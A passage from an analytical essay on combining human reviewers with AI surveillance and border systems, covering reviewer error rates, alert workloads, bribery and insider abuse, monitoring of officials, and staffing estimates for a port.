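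The volunteers missed the largest share of false matches at the strictest settings, where the only strangers the system still matches look very much alike. Loosening the threshold to suit the reviewers would still be a mistake, because more false matches would get through overall. In a million comparisons between strangers, a system that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who miss 8.5 percent let through 85. At one pair in 100,000, there are only ten false matches, so reviewers let through about two even if they miss 21 percent. The choice of supplier also matters, because reviewers missed nearly twice as many of one system's false matches as another's, even though the systems were about equally accurate.

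An agency can also combine the human and machine judgements without letting either overrule the other. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) used data from 73 people, including 27 forensic examiners, who had rated how sure they were that two photos showed the same person. The researchers put an algorithm's similarity scores on the same scale and averaged them with the human ratings. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen mismatched one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The algorithm scored 0.947. Averaging helped when the person's accuracy was within about 0.09 of the algorithm's, even if the person was less accurate. When the researchers averaged ratings only for those people and used the algorithm alone in place of the rest, average accuracy rose to 0.969.

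A human reviewer makes an AI system harder to cheat because people and machines make different mistakes, and an impostor has to fool both. If a mask gets past an automated gate 5 percent of the time and past an officer 14 percent of the time, and the two fail independently, it gets past both 0.7 percent of the time. A good look-alike will get through more often than that, because the resemblance works on both. People and machines agree to some extent on which faces look alike, so the gain is limited, and it shrinks as algorithms improve and fewer people come close to their accuracy. Requiring both to accept also turns away more honest travellers. If the gate rejects 1 percent of them and the officer 6 percent, about 7 percent fail at least one check.

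If reviewers must see the machine's answer, showing them a similarity score is safer than showing them only a verdict. Mueller and colleagues showed one group the system's score and another only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but those who saw only the verdict were more biased towards answering "match", which helps impostors. Those who saw the score relied on the machine less when the score was close to the system's threshold.

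### Ten thousand alerts a day

The 99 percent accurate scan of a million people raised about 10,000 alerts. If the scan ran every day and each alert took five minutes to check, each day's alerts would take about 833 hours, or roughly 104 eight-hour shifts. An employee works perhaps 220 shifts a year, so the police would need about 173 reviewers to cover every day, not counting the officers who make arrests.

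Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a trade-off. A system that acts on its own is fast, but its small error rate leads to thousands of wrongful actions, while human checks create a bottleneck that removes much of the speed the state paid for.

Opponents can exploit the bottleneck with decoys. If decoys double the number of alerts and the staff stays the same, each alert gets two and a half minutes. Hua and colleagues found that people changed their answers after seeing the machine's on 18 percent of pairs when they had two seconds to look, and on 15 percent when they had ten. The effect was small, and a reviewer with two and a half minutes is under much less time pressure. At ten times the normal load, though, reviewers would have 30 seconds for each case, which may involve messages, contacts and travel records, and agreeing with the machine would be the quickest way through the queue.

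The police could hire more reviewers. They could also raise the threshold for an alert, but that makes evasion easier. Or they could let software close the least suspicious alerts, but then no reviewer would see an alert that an opponent had made look harmless.

### Reviewers and operators for sale

A reviewer who can clear an alert can take a bribe to do so. A smuggler facing an automated gate with no staff has nobody to bribe, so adding a reviewer makes bribery possible again.

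Software can at least make a bribe less useful. A smuggler who has bribed the inspector in lane four can choose that lane. If software sends each alert at random to one of 104 reviewers in another city, a bribed reviewer has less than a 1 percent chance of receiving the smuggler's alert. Requiring two reviewers to agree makes the bribe even less likely to work. The smuggler would then do better to bribe the person who controls the assignments or someone who can edit the watchlist.

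A 2022 case in China's Henan province shows what someone with that kind of access can do. During the covid pandemic, a code on each person's phone turned green, yellow or red, and a red code could bar its holder from travel, public places or leaving home. After a corruption scandal at several rural banks, depositors who could not withdraw their savings planned to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that local officials reportedly stopped them by remotely turning their codes red. The city's disciplinary authorities later counted 1,317 affected depositors and punished five officials.

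People with authority over the system changed its output by hand, so nobody had to fool the software. The guards who checked phones at stations then responded as they would have to a real infection. A person who only confirms that a code is red can't protect against someone who can make it red. The officials got what they wanted for a few days, but the scandal hurt the national government by showing the public that local officials could use a health measure against anyone. A more useful check would have required a second person, from an agency that did not answer to those officials, to approve every manual change.

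Operators also sell data from the cameras. In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a volunteer with the Russian digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, sent her photo and about 16,000 roubles to an online seller and received a list of places where Moscow's cameras had recorded her face over the previous month. Investigators suspected police officers of supplying the data. In 2024 researchers at the security company SpyCloud described how brokers in China openly recruited insiders at government agencies and companies to look up people's records for customers. Both cases show that a market exists, but not how many insiders take part.

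Such sales can endanger a ruler more than an ordinary bribe does, because a corrupt camera operator may be able to report where a minister's car has been all month, not just where one patrol officer saw it. Limiting each operator to assigned cases and recording every search would reduce the danger, though someone would have to review the records.

### Machines that watch the officers

A ruler can also have AI monitor the human enforcers. Software could flag an inspector who clears one haulage company unusually often, or an operator who searches for people unconnected to any case.

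This method works better for detecting bribery than dissent, because bribery is more common. Suppose 20 of 1,000 officers are corrupt, and the software flags 80 percent of them and 5 percent of the honest ones. That makes 16 corrupt officers and 49 honest ones, so about one in four of those flagged is corrupt. An anti-corruption unit can investigate 65 people. If the 1,000 officers instead included a single plotter, and the software had the same error rates, only about one flag in 60 would be correct.

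Disloyalty is hard to predict because it is rare and, more fundamentally, because it may not be planned. If a soldier would refuse to shoot only after others had refused, software that read all his messages might find discontent but no plot.

The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that a Chinese anti-corruption system called Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials in misconduct since 2012 by comparing their records across many government databases. Only a small share of counties and cities used it, and several local governments had since switched it off. The system depended on the officials it monitored to keep it running, which is a more basic weakness than any error in the software.

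Several groups would have reason to deceive such a system. Corrupt officers could learn which patterns it looks for and sell too few clearances a month to be flagged, though this would at least limit the damage. An ambitious colonel could plant suspicious searches under a rival's login. A foreign intelligence service could fake evidence of contact between its agents and the ruler's most capable generals so that the ruler dismisses them, which may be easier than recruiting them.

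The staff who run the monitoring would also gain power over everyone else, as the head of a secret police force does today. Soldiers who know that software reads their messages may resent it, as they resent other measures against coups, and resentful soldiers are more likely to defect. Monitoring therefore makes the most sense for customs officers and camera operators, whose work leaves detailed records, and the least for the army.

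### Which pairings work, and how many people they need

The table uses the port with 20,000 passengers a day to estimate roughly how many staff each arrangement needs. Automated gates there handle 16,000 passengers, and four officers check the rest, taking 30 seconds per passenger. The table assumes that the gates refer the 2 percent of their passengers with scores closest to the threshold for a two-minute check. It also assumes five-minute checks on a random 1 percent, and 50 manual overrides a day that each take a second person five minutes to approve.

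| Arrangement | Officers needed per day | Weakness it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Officer and gate both judge everybody | 21 in total | Tricks that fool only one of them |
| Officer checks the closest scores | 1.3 extra | Look-alikes and some morphs |
| Officer checks random passengers | 1.7 extra | Deception that raises no alert |
| Second person approves overrides | 0.5 extra | Bribed reviewers and operators |
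| Reserve takes over if the gates fail | 17 extra, on call | A failure of every gate at once |

Having both an officer and a gate check everyone is the strongest defence against spoofing, but it saves no staff. Having officers check only the scores closest to the threshold takes far fewer staff. In the earlier example, the blended photo scored 0.89 against a threshold of 0.85, so it would go to an officer, who could take fingerprints instead of relying on the face.

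Random checks catch very few impostors directly. If one passenger in 10,000 carries a morphed passport, 160 checks a day will include one about every two months, and the officer may not spot it. The checks are mainly useful for revealing the problem if it is common. The agency can learn faster by sending its own staff through with morphs and masks. This also addresses two of the reasons people do badly at this work, because officers see impostors more often and find out when they have missed one.

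The three measures that need few staff together require three or four extra officers, bringing the total to about eight. A ruler can therefore get most of the protection against quiet deception with far fewer than the 21 people who worked there before. The fifth premise holds for this purpose, provided the remaining officers are good at the work and can see more than alerts.

The number of officers stays high because a reserve is needed in case all the gates fail. Without it, the four officers would need more than five days of eight-hour shifts to check one day's passengers. Many rulers would accept that risk at a port, which can close for a day or borrow staff from elsewhere, but an army has to keep operating during an uprising. A ruler who wants soldiers ready to replace armed machines needs nearly as many as before, and a force that large could also remove the ruler.
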